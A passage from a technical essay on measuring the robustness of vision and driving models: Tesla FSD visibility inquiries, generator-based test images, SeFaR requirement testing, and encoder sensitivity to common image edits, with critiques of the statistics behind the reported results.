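In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for what amounts to a sensitivity profile in metres. For each set of sensors, Tesla must give the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, the agency wants a physical measure such as visibility range, which the simulator's percentages lack. NHTSA also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

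The letter defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle can't clear for itself, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. This leaves out two conditions that the NIST study includes. The investigation therefore mostly excludes night, which ranks near the top in the simulations.

Tesla's answers on detection distances were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight other requests, including those for crash details, test results and a full list of software changes.

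NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even complete answers may not show how much more dangerous FSD is in fog than in clear weather. Nine crashes in poor visibility could be a high rate or a low one, depending on how far the cars drove in those conditions.

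## Gradual shifts and caption edits made with image generators

A filter changes pixels regardless of what the picture shows, so it can't put snow on a dog's back or turn a canvas backpack into a leather one. A simulator can, but only if someone has built a three-dimensional model of the dog or the backpack. Image generators don't need such a model. They are usually diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description, until a picture remains. A tester can ask for "a dog in heavy snow" and get test images of a scene that nobody has photographed.

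The generator can change other things as well. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, for photos of a plate in the grass. A classifier trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of the plates, mainly because almost all of them were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. With a generator fitted to ImageNet's own plates, accuracy was 90% without grass, 75% with grass and 6% with empty plates. The researchers then photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and on grass, and confirmed that the lack of food was the main cause.

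Textual inversion fitted the generator to ImageNet by learning a new "word" for each class from the training photographs, without changing the generator's weights. Putting the word for the plate class in a prompt, for example, produces plates like the ones in ImageNet.

### Turning up a shift in steps

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same learned words and adds severity levels. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six of the shifts are weather conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and eight are styles, such as cartoon, pencil sketch and plush toy.

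For every pair of class and shift, they train a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights. The adapter learns the difference between, say, "a red fox" and "a red fox in heavy snow". If θ stands for the generator's weights and Δ for the adapter, the weights at scale s are

θ(s) = θ + s · Δ

At s = 0 the generator produces the ordinary fox. Starting from the same random noise with a larger s gives much the same fox in more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, when the picture's layout forms, so it mostly changes appearance rather than shape. Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours.

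The benchmark uses scales from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, but doubling the scale doesn't double the amount of snow. Measured by a CLIP-based score, the shift grew stronger in only 73% of the half-unit steps. Human viewers could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the images at scale 1 and in 84% at scale 2.5. A tiny accuracy drop at scale 1 is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the shift isn't clearly visible in most of those images.

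Because each picture exists at several scales, a tester can find the point at which the model first gets it wrong:

Failure point(x) = smallest s for which f(x at scale s) ≠ y

Each image has its own failure point, whereas critical severity is defined for a whole test set. A histogram of failure points shows whether failures build up gradually or cluster at a particular scale. They build up gradually under snow, but under cartoon style many images fail at scale 1.5. Given the step size, the actual failure points of those images lie somewhere between 1 and 1.5.

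### Removing the bad images

At a high scale, the adapter can distort the fox so much that it is no longer recognizable, so Dünkel and colleagues run four automatic checks on each image. Two use CLIP to compare the image with a written description of the class, with and without the shift. The other two compare the image with its unshifted version, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They discard the image if it fails two of the four checks.

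On hand-labelled images, this filter removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the bad ones but also 36% of the good ones, many of which were the hard images that a robustness test needs. In a final check of 300 images from the benchmark, people found three (1%) that didn't show the class.

The final benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images, with the same number at every scale. Keeping only pictures that are valid at every scale makes comparisons between severities fair, but it excludes those in which the object fades early. The remaining images are fairly easy to classify. ResNet-50 gets 91% of the unshifted ones right, compared with 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, although the choice of classes may explain part of that gap.

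### Which shifts are hardest, and for which model?

Style changes reduce accuracy far more than weather does. In the plots for five architectures in the supplement to *CNS-Bench* (2025), accuracy drops reach roughly 40 percentage points for cartoons and 30 for pencil sketches, but only about 10 to 15 for the six kinds of weather. Part of the cartoon drop may be a labelling problem. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models switch to the answer "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and isn't clearly wrong for a cartoon fox.

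The weather results matter more for outdoor cameras, and they can be compared with real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on generated weather. Accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and then fell, with fog lowering it most. Fog was also hardest in the real photographs, with 62.5% accuracy against 66.2% for rain and 70.3% for snow. But only 24 of those photographs showed fog, so the fog accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points and the agreement could easily be luck.

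The real photographs were also much harder overall. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences, such as poor image quality and objects partly out of view. Generated weather may also be easier than real weather. Until someone separates the two explanations, it is unclear how well the size of the drops in generated weather predicts performance outdoors.

The benchmark's main argument for using several scales is that the ranking of models can change between them. These accuracies are averages over all 14 shifts:

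| | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in which people clearly saw the shift | – | 24% | 49% | 76% | 84% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

CLIP ranks last on unshifted images and first at the highest scale, but the filter that selected the images also used CLIP. Images in which CLIP no longer recognizes the object are more likely to be discarded, which could inflate its score. ConvNeXt and VMamba, which were not used in the filter, also swap places, though only by a point or two.

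Whether the ranking of models changes with scale also depends on the type of shift. Under painting style, a standard vision transformer does better than the other architectures at low scales and worse at high ones, while under cartoon style the ranking stays the same at every scale. An engineer choosing between models should compare them at the severity expected in service.

Some evidence also suggests that the generated styles resemble real ones. Dünkel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of their images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27% to 38%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell 2 points.

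### From one caption edit to three

An adapter needs a list of shifts drawn up in advance, but a language model can propose the changes instead. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real photograph. One model writes a caption for it, and a language model then changes one thing in that caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (from photo to sculpture, for example). A diffusion model edits the photograph to match. In one case, changing the huskies in front of a dog sled to schnauzers made a classifier miss the sled.

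Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points across four models. To check that the editing process wasn't responsible, Prabhu and colleagues passed the photographs through the generator with their captions unchanged, and accuracy moved by at most 0.4 points. This is a good control for the generator's style, but it can't detect edits that make the original label wrong. People judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the other 5% were all counted as errors, they could account for much of a 4-point drop.

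Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, build on this idea but pile up the edits and search for the most damaging ones. The name refers to changes larger than adversarial noise and smaller than a move to a different kind of image, such as sketches. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, receives a simple caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and writes ten variants. Each one adds another subject, changes an attribute of the dragonfly or changes the context.
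2. A second language model rejects captions that read as implausible.
3. An image generator, SDXL, draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector, OWL-ViT, rejects pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.
5. A surrogate, a classifier that stands in for the models to be tested later, scores the rest. The picture with the highest loss wins, and its caption becomes the starting point for the next round.

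The plausibility check uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a caption of N words (strictly, word pieces),

Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before it) )

At the perplexity limit of 80, a language model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words. This limit filters out garbled sentences but not strange scenes. After three rounds, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. Cameras would rarely capture such a scene in ordinary use, so it is only loosely a natural perturbation.

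For classification, the original photograph supplies only the label, and the generator draws a new picture each time. Three rounds take about 1.7 minutes of GPU time per image, compared with 19 minutes for LANCE's single edit. However, a new dragonfly may differ from the original in size, pose and position as well as surroundings. LANCE and later work that edits real images to test a written requirement keep more of the original scene, so they come closer to a sweep.

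### What the search found

Sivakumar and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 45% across image classification benchmarks and by about 23% when vision-language models answered questions about pictures. The classification loss depends heavily on the number of edits. Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. A second comparison, apparently with the same generator and language model, gives 31.6% after three edits, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

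When searches on 268 images were each limited to one kind of edit, adding another subject did the most harm, almost as much as a search that could use all three kinds. Changing attributes or context did less harm. In LANCE, by contrast, background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes of medium.

The two rankings don't really conflict, because they measure different things. Prabhu and colleagues averaged the change in the model's confidence, up or down, on 15 classes known for making models rely on background. Sivakumar and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest images they could find, and their "subject" edits added a second object to the picture. In LANCE, a subject edit may just replace one companion with another.

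### Is the generator to blame?

Sivakumar and colleagues also used the generator to make images of each ImageNet class without any edits. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, and for some models it rose, so the artificial look of the images can't explain a large drop in accuracy.

The edits don't necessarily explain the whole drop in accuracy. A generator that draws a lone dragonfly well may draw a poor one among planets and teacups, and a control image containing only a dragonfly can't show that. The choice of generator also affects accuracy, which averaged 77.0% after one edit with SDXL but 61.3% with PixArt-Σ. Sivakumar and colleagues correctly stress that accuracy falls with each further edit whichever generator they use, but a 16-point gap is large when the choice of generator should make no difference.

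Other tests also put the unedited images through the generator. For example, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has Google's Gemini redraw its ordinary images with the same object, background, lighting and camera angle, so the ordinary and altered images share one generator's style. This is closer to a matched comparison than drawing a new object from a one-line caption, but it still can't show whether the edited scenes came out worse. The plates that Vendrow and colleagues photographed provided that kind of evidence, and a few staged photographs of the most damaging edits would be easy to add to any of these studies.

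A more serious problem is that some pictures don't contain the object at all. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the detector's answers with those of seven people on 699 images made without the detector in the pipeline. The people and the detector agreed on 521 images. The detector rejected 99 images that contained the object and accepted 79 that didn't.

Only accepted images reach the benchmark, so the 79 errors should be measured as a share of those, not of all 699 images, where they make up 11%. The supplement gives the detector's precision, the share of accepted images that really contain the object, as 84%. The 79 errors are then the other 16%, so the detector accepted about 79 / 0.16 = 494 images, and about one in six of them lacked the object. The main text calls the same 84% "recall", a different measure, but this makes little difference, because even if all 521 agreements were acceptances,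 the errors would be 79 out of 600, or 13%.

A classifier is marked wrong if it doesn't report a dragonfly in an image that has none. The share of such images may be even higher in the final selection, because the search selects images that give the surrogate a high loss, and images without a dragonfly usually do. Missing objects could account for a good part of the drop in accuracy after one edit. They are unlikely to explain an accuracy of 24% after three edits, unless crowded captions make the object vanish much more often.

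### The worst case found is not the average

Suppose a tester makes m edited versions of each of n images, and let xᵢₑ be version e of image i. The average accuracy and the accuracy on the hardest version are

Average = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σₑ 1[ f(xᵢₑ) = yᵢ ]

Worst found = (1/n) Σᵢ minₑ 1[ f(xᵢₑ) = yᵢ ]

The second measure counts an image as correct only if the model gets every version right, so trying more edits can lower the score but never raise it.

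Average accuracy and accuracy on the hardest version of each image can rank perturbation types differently. For example, a tester might make ten versions of each image with an added object and ten with a changed colour. Suppose the model fails on exactly one of the added-object versions of every image, but fails on all ten colour versions of a fifth of the images and none of the rest. Average accuracy is then 90% for added objects and 80% for colour changes, so colour changes are harder by that measure. If the tester keeps only the hardest version of each image, accuracy falls to 0% for added objects and stays at 80% for colour changes.

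A similar effect may explain the ranking on 268 images. There are far more objects to add to a scene than plausible colours for a dragonfly, so a search among subjects has more chances to find one that causes a severe failure. The ranking shows where a search finds the worst failures, but an engineer who wants to know how much a typical bystander or parked van lowers accuracy needs the average drop across such additions.

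In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) report results for both kinds of test. They generated pictures of 113 kinds of object with hundreds of backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. A large version of CLIP recognised between 94% and 96% of them, so these changes were easy on average. The researchers then kept only the images that four surrogate models all misclassified and had people check them, which left 4,835. Three other versions of CLIP scored about 22% on these.

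Selection alone can cause a drop this large. When Zhang and colleagues picked ordinary ImageNet photographs by the same rule, without changing the background or material, the accuracy of one of those CLIP models fell from 68% to 11%.

It is not entirely clear how strictly the Goldilocks benchmark selects pictures. The algorithm keeps one picture per photograph in each round, but the published counts list 54,008 pictures from 9,950 photographs after the first edit. Even if the reported accuracies include all of these pictures, they aren't averages over typical edits, because the second and third rounds build on the earlier captions that hurt performance the most.

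### Weaknesses that models share

When researchers choose the hardest images for one model, the drop in a second model's accuracy measures the weaknesses the two models share. If their failures were unrelated, the second model's accuracy would not change. Zhang and colleagues selected images on which several surrogates, the models used for selection, all failed. Unseen models did worse as the required number of surrogates rose, but requiring more than four made little further difference. Sivakumar and colleagues selected images with ResNet-50 and found large drops in accuracy for stronger classifiers too. Five other surrogates gave similar results.

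They also looked for edits that all six surrogates found hardest. To see whether the weakness extended further, they compared the accuracy of three other models on these images with their accuracy on other edits of the same source image:

| Edit | Images that all six surrogates found hardest | Change in accuracy of three other models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloon | 569 | −11.9 |
| Room | 353 | −2.2 |
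| Telephone booth | 166 | −9.4 |
| Chandelier | 114 | −2.4 |
| Ceiling | 78 | −3.0 |

The counts partly reflect how often the language model proposed each edit. It proposed balloons for 848 of the 1,000 classes and a sidewalk for only 39, and the sidewalk was the hardest edit for all six surrogates in just one image. The accuracy column is the better guide, and two edits stand out there. Both add an object that has its own ImageNet category, "balloon" and "pay-phone". If a model labels a picture of a dragonfly in front of a hot-air balloon as "balloon", the label matches an object in the picture, but the scoring counts it as an error.

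Sivakumar and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that the models share vulnerabilities, but the models may share only a tendency to name the largest object in view. People in the human check could answer that they saw both the labelled object and the one the model had named. A count of those answers would help settle the question, but the paper reports only how well people and the detector agreed on the labelled object.

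Methods that help with filters don't seem to help with images made with generators. AugMix and DeepAugment, which improve scores on ImageNet-C, made ResNet-50 slightly worse on ImageNet-D, and adversarial training did not significantly improve results on the Goldilocks images.

To include the hot-air balloon in a sensitivity profile, a tester would add one to every picture in a fixed test set, keep all the results in which the original object is still visible, and count either object as a correct answer. The remaining drop in accuracy would be the balloon's average effect, which the tester could compare with the effect of adding a harmless object such as a suitcase.

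## SeFaR: finding the scene features that break driving and rover models

Anyone running a sweep has to list the perturbation types and decide how finely to divide them. "A different vehicle ahead" could be one entry or twenty, one for each colour and body type. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) start with broad entries and split those that cause failures. They tried this method, SeFaR, on a driving model and two rover models, one of which detects large rocks on Mars.

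### Requirements instead of labels

A driving model outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, and many values may be acceptable in the same scene. SeFaR therefore checks the output against a requirement rather than a single correct label. It takes this approach from *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025). Each requirement has a precondition, which describes the scene, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. For example, the precondition of requirement S1 is that a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, and the postcondition is that the car does not accelerate. The seven driving requirements, S1 to S7, come from Virginia's traffic code.

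To test a requirement, *RBT4DNN* selects the training images that meet the precondition, fine-tunes an image generator on them and generates 1,000 new scenes. These scenes differ in many ways, so a failure shows that the model broke the requirement but not which part of the scene was responsible. Sometimes the requirement itself is at fault. For example, the driving model often failed S2, which requires it to slow down for a red or yellow light, and in the failing images the light was far down the road. *RBT4DNN* suggests that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the requirement.

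SeFaR edits existing scenes instead, one feature at a time. Let N be the model and Δ(x, f) the image x after an edit to feature f. The model is robust if, for every image x and every feature f that is irrelevant to the precondition,

[ pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x)) ] ⇒ [ pre(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ post(N(Δ(x, f))) ]

where ⇒ means "if … then". In words, a model that obeys the rule on the original image must also obey it on the edited one. If the edit breaks the precondition, the rule no longer applies and the output can't count as a failure.

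The features form trees, which a person who knows the domain writes in advance:

```
VehicleInFront → Type (truck, bus, sedan, ...) and Color (black, green, blue, ...)
Background     → Natural, ManMade, ...
Weather        → dust storm, strong winds, sun glare
```

The dots stand for features that nobody has listed. The tree must exclude any feature that the precondition depends on. Under a rule about stopped school buses, for example, vehicle type is relevant, because an edit could turn the bus into a sedan.

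### One requirement, step by step

For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues start with 100 images that meet the precondition and on which the model already satisfies the postcondition. An image-editing model makes 10 versions of each image per feature, which gives 1,000 tests. For S1, the first round goes like this:

1. The prompt tells the editing model to replace the vehicle in front and leave the rest of the scene alone.
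2. The driving model processes the edited images. Whenever it accelerates, SeFaR stores the original and the edited image as a failing pair.
3. A vision-language model compares the two images in each failing pair and lists what changed. The prompt asks about the next level of the tree, here colour and type. At lower levels it also asks for changes that the tree doesn't list.
4. A clustering program groups descriptions with similar meanings, so that "blue" and "dark blue" count as one feature. The largest groups supply the features for the next round.

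The second round changed only the colour or only the type. Green, blue and teal emerged as colours that led to failures, although teal wasn't in the original tree. Among the types, trucks appeared in the most failures. Editing these features directly gave the following results:

| Edit to the vehicle in front | Tests in which the car accelerated |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
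| Green truck | 25.5% |

The last round is essential because the clustering uses only failing pairs, and a feature that is common among them may be common among all pairs. In the paper's example, the "blue" group covers 69% of the image pairs, but when the researchers specifically asked for blue vehicles, only 11.3% of the tests failed, far fewer than for green. The editing model probably produces blue often when the prompt only asks for a new colour.

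People who read such groups can make the same mistake. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed 15 participants groups of images on which a model did poorly. Even when a description matched most of the images in a group, the model didn't necessarily do poorly on all images matching that description. Participants also drew different conclusions from the same group. Prabhu and colleagues had criticised several earlier methods for explaining failures without testing the explanations, and SeFaR's repeated rounds are a sensible response to that criticism.

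### Why do green trucks fail less often?

The model fails 25.5% of the green-truck tests, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the effects of colour and type added up. This is also lower than the failure rate for green vehicles in general. Turning a green vehicle into a truck therefore seems to help the model, although turning a vehicle into a truck without specifying the colour causes some failures. Perhaps trucks are easier to detect in any colour because they fill more of the picture, but the paper doesn't test this.

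The 14-point difference is probably real, but it is less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent tests, because the ten edits of each image are not independent. In the extreme case where all ten always pass or fail together, the 1,000 tests count as only 100, and the standard error of the difference rises from about 2 points to 6.5. The difference is still slightly more than twice the standard error. The 0.8-point difference between blue vehicles and trucks is too small to interpret.

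To fix the model, an engineer would do better to collect images of green vehicles of all kinds than to concentrate on green trucks. An engineer who assumed that the worst case combines the worst colour with the worst type would have collected the wrong images.

### Broad and narrow features

For S1, the failure rate rose at each step from "vehicle in front" down to particular colours and types. Editing the background had the opposite pattern:

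| Edit | S3: accelerate at a green light | S5: don't steer left from the leftmost lane | S6: don't steer left towards a close vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole background | 63.7% | 90.3% | 85.6% |
| Lighting | 19.2% | 29.1% | – |
| Traffic-light pole | – | 26.7% | – |
| Lighting and traffic-light pole | – | 51.3% | – |

These are failure rates, while the paper's text gives pass rates for the whole background (36.3%, 9.7% and 14.4%). A dash means the text gives no figure.

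The number of things a single edit changes explains both patterns. An edit to a vehicle's colour usually produces one new colour, so the failure rate for "colour" is an average over the colours the editing model produces. Suppose one edit in ten makes the vehicle green, green fails 40% of the time and no other colour ever fails. The failure rate for "colour" is only 4%, and the tester finds the problem only by asking for green. An edit to the background can change the trees, the buildings and the light all at once. Any of these changes may cause a failure, so the broad category can have a higher failure rate than any of its parts.

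This makes it risky to rank features of different breadth. Someone who compared "background" under S5 with "green vehicle" under S1 would conclude that the model is far more sensitive to the background (90.3% versus 39.7%). Comparing "lighting" with "green vehicle" would instead rank the green vehicle higher. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the two requirements test different outputs. The tester should at least choose types that change about the same amount of the scene.

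Testing a wide range of perturbations can also matter when comparing models. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) altered the internal activations of image generators to change either coarse properties, such as an object's shape and colour, or fine ones, such as edges and textures. Classifiers trained to withstand small pixel attacks were more robust to the fine changes but less robust to the coarse ones, so a profile containing only textures would have made that training look like a clear improvement.

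Dilution can also make the search miss failures, because SeFaR can drop a feature if the model appears robust to it, which saves a lot of computation. When the researchers edited the weather on Mars without specifying which kind, there were no failures, but most of the images showed strong winds. They tested the individual kinds of weather anyway and found that 2.4% of the dust-storm images caused the rover model to miss a big rock. A search that dropped every feature without failures would have stopped at "weather". An ordinary test set could not have revealed the problem either, because the available data contained no dust storms.

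The combination of lighting and a traffic-light pole has a failure rate of 51.3%, and Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the model's vulnerability. But if each change caused failures independently of the other, the expected rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.291) × (1 − 0.267) = 0.48

or 48%, which is well within the margin of error. The combination is worse than either change alone, as one would expect when there are two ways to fail, and the figures give little reason to think that one change makes the model more sensitive to the other.

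The experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center has to detect traffic cones and pedestrians. Changing the natural or man-made surroundings as a group caused more failures than changing individual elements. Tree shadows were one of the individual changes that made the model miss a cone.

### The direction of the background failures

Background edits caused no failures at all for four of the seven driving requirements. Listing all seven by what the car must do shows a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss:

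| Requirement | Situation | The car must | Failures after background edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Vehicle close ahead | Not accelerate | 0% |
| S2 | Red or yellow light | Slow down | 0% |
| S3 | Green light, no vehicle close ahead | Accelerate | 63.7% |
| S4 | Rightmost lane | Not steer right | 0% |
| S7 | Vehicle close on the right | Not steer right | 0% |
| S5 | Leftmost lane | Not steer left | 90.3% |
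| S6 | Vehicle close on the left | Not steer left | 85.6% |

A model would produce this pattern if it tended to slow down and steer slightly left whenever the background changed. In that case, its output may have shifted just as much under S1, S2, S4 and S7, but in a direction those rules allow, so the zeros don't show that it ignores the background there. This is only an inference from pass rates, and checking the steering and acceleration values would settle it.

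Those values would also show how serious the failures are, since a 90% failure rate could mean that the car swerves or that its steering barely changes. *RBT4DNN*, the source of these requirements, sets the threshold at zero, so the slightest steering to the left fails S5. On a straight road, the correct steering angle is already close to zero. The driving model's mean squared error was 0.010 for steering and 0.331 for acceleration, or typical errors of about 0.1 and 0.6. Some of the 100 original images may therefore have passed only narrowly, and a harmless edit could make them fail.

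Recording the size of the change would separate the two. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) does this for classifiers. It calls an irrelevant feature spurious if changing it moves the model's score for the target class by more than a set threshold, even if the final answer remains correct. In a test for eyeglasses, changing a person's eyebrows or the sunlight lowered the score in some images and caused an error in others.

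Their method, Detect, also finds unlisted features, but it uses an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control roughly one visible trait each. Detect estimates how strongly each setting affects the classifier's score, keeps the most influential ones and changes them one at a time. A vision-language model then names the trait and judges whether it is relevant to the task. Detect doesn't need a tree, but its generator must be trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. The settings also overlap slightly, so changing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows. In such cases Chen and colleagues treat the feature as relevant and ignore the side effect.

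Traces left by SeFaR's editing model might contribute to the background failures, and the paper reports no test in which the editing model redraws a scene without changing it. But narrower background edits also leave traces, and most of those tests passed, so traces alone are unlikely to explain a 90% failure rate.

### Did the edits break the precondition?

A SeFaR result counts as a failure only if the precondition still holds after the edit. For the driving and Ames rover images, the researchers checked this with trained classifiers, one for each feature in the precondition. For the Mars images, they asked a vision-language model whether big rocks were present. On average, 93.4% of the edited images passed the check. The lowest rates were for S3, where 84.3% passed after edits to the whole background, 80.5% after edits to its natural parts and 71.4% after edits to tree density.

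SeFaR's published algorithm counts every violation of the postcondition without first removing images that fail this check. For S3 with the whole background, 63.7% of the tests failed and 15.7% of the images apparently no longer met the precondition. Even if all of those images were among the failures, the model would still do badly, with valid failures in 48.0% of the tests, or 57% of the valid images. If none of them were, the failure rate among valid images would be 76%.

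The narrower results for S3 are less secure. The failure rate for lighting is 19.2%, and 28.6% of the tree-density images didn't pass the check. The paper doesn't say what share of the lighting images didn't pass, but if it is similar, invalid images could account for all the lighting failures.

This has happened before with the same requirement. In *RBT4DNN*, 11.3% of the generated S3 scenes failed. When the researchers inspected 30 of the failures, all 30 showed a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead, so the driving model had been right not to accelerate. They estimate the share of false alarms as

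False alarms = (1 − share of failing images that meet the precondition) × failure rate

which here is (1 − 0) × 11.3%, or all of the failures. After they removed scenes with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 tests failed. The formula uses the share among failing images, while SeFaR's 84.3% is a share of all images. A high overall share doesn't rule out that most of the failures are invalid, unless the failure rate is as high as it is for the whole background.

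Mozumder and colleagues reply that the classifiers underestimate how often the edited images still meet the precondition. They looked at images from the three S3 features with the lowest rates and found that the road and surrounding objects had not changed. This is plausible, because the classifiers are only 94.5% accurate on average and S3 requires several of them to be right at once. The classifiers in *RBT4DNN* confirmed the driving preconditions in only 94.8%, on average, of the unedited test images that met them.

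But according to the same reply, the green light is not always clearly visible in the original image. If a person can't see a green light, it seems wrong to fault the model for not accelerating. The original images for S3 should have had a visible light, and the tester should have checked that the edits did not change it, especially since traffic lights are part of the man-made background.

The traffic-light pole raises a similar question under S5. That rule applies only outside intersections, but a traffic-light pole suggests that one is near, and a car in the leftmost lane may have a good reason to steer left there. An expert might have removed "traffic-light pole" from the tree, but the vision-language model added it after the expert had finished. Discovered features need the same relevance check as listed ones before anyone reports their failure rates.

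### Chance findings

As more perturbation types are tested, more differences will look significant by chance, and a search that discovers features keeps adding types to test. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in Slice Finder, a tool that searches tabular data for subgroups on which a model does poorly.

Slice Finder controls this by starting with a fixed allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each significant finding restores some. This keeps the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected total discoveries below a chosen limit. A subgroup must also differ from the rest of the data by a minimum amount, because in a large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

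Slice Finder also stops dividing a subgroup once it finds a problem there, because larger groups affect the model's overall performance more and are easier to describe. SeFaR instead divides the features that fail. This gives an engineer a more specific lead, such as green vehicles rather than vehicles in general, but it requires testing more features, and the SeFaR paper reports no correction for the number tested.

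This matters more for small results than for large ones. Suppose SeFaR examined 40 features that all had a true failure rate of 15%. With 100 original images, the standard error of each measured rate could be as large as 3.6 points, and the highest of the 40 rates would then typically be about 23%. The 19.2% rate for lighting would not stand out, but the 39.7% rate for green vehicles clearly would.

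The dust-storm result is the most fragile. A 2.4% failure rate is 24 failures in 1,000 tests, and with 10 edits per image they could all come from three Martian landscapes. Sun glare caused no failures. Suppose three images failed only in dust and none failed only in glare. If the two conditions were equally hard, McNemar's test gives a 25% probability of a split at least this uneven. A rover team should treat dust storms as a suspected weakness and test them on more landscapes.

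The same precaution would help with every discovered feature. SeFaR makes new edits when it tests a discovered feature, which guards against a few unlucky pictures from the editing model. But these edits start from the same 100 images, so any peculiarity of those scenes carries over from the discovery to the test. Measuring the selected features on a second set of 100 images that the search hasn't used would remove that problem, though it would require another 1,000 edits per feature.

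## Image encoders and vision-language models under everyday edits

Many perception systems now start from a large ready-made image encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2, and add a smaller program that turns its output, called an embedding, into a class, a depth map or an answer to a question. Blur that changes the embedding can affect every program that uses it, so the encoder's sensitivity is worth measuring before building anything on it.

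*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2 are to each of nine edits from the ImageNet-C list, including JPEG compression, defocus blur and frost. The edits were applied to ImageNet photographs and to pictures of food and indoor scenes.

### Profiling an encoder without labels

The embeddings all have length 1, so each one is a point on a sphere. For each image, the researchers apply an edit at five evenly spaced severities and measure how widely the resulting points spread. If e₁ … eₘ are the embeddings of the versions of one image, the three measures are

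Cosine measure = (1 − smallest cosine between any eᵢ and eⱼ) / 2

Euclidean measure = (largest distance between any eᵢ and eⱼ) / 2

Divergence radius = radius of the smallest ball that contains all the eᵢ

All three are 0 if the edit has no effect on the embedding, and none can exceed 1. The Euclidean measure is the square root of the cosine measure. The divergence radius differs from both when points spread around the sphere. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are about as scattered as they can be, but their smallest cosine is −0.5, which gives a cosine measure of 0.75 and a Euclidean measure of 0.87. The smallest ball around them has a radius of 1.

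In practice, the choice of measure matters little. With five or six points, the radius is at most about 30% larger than the Euclidean measure, and everyday edits never spread embeddings around the whole sphere.

This procedure needs no labels because it compares an image only with altered copies of itself. Liu and colleagues then used labelled images to check whether the radius predicts loss of accuracy. Their CLIP classifier picks the class whose written description has the embedding closest to the image's, while their DINOv2 classifier adds one trained layer to the encoder. The table shows the average drops in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows how much DINOv2's depth error rises from 0.35 on clean indoor scenes.

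| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, food | DINOv2, ImageNet | DINOv2, food | Rise in depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 0.03 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 0.04 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 12.7 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 0.12 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
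| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.00 |

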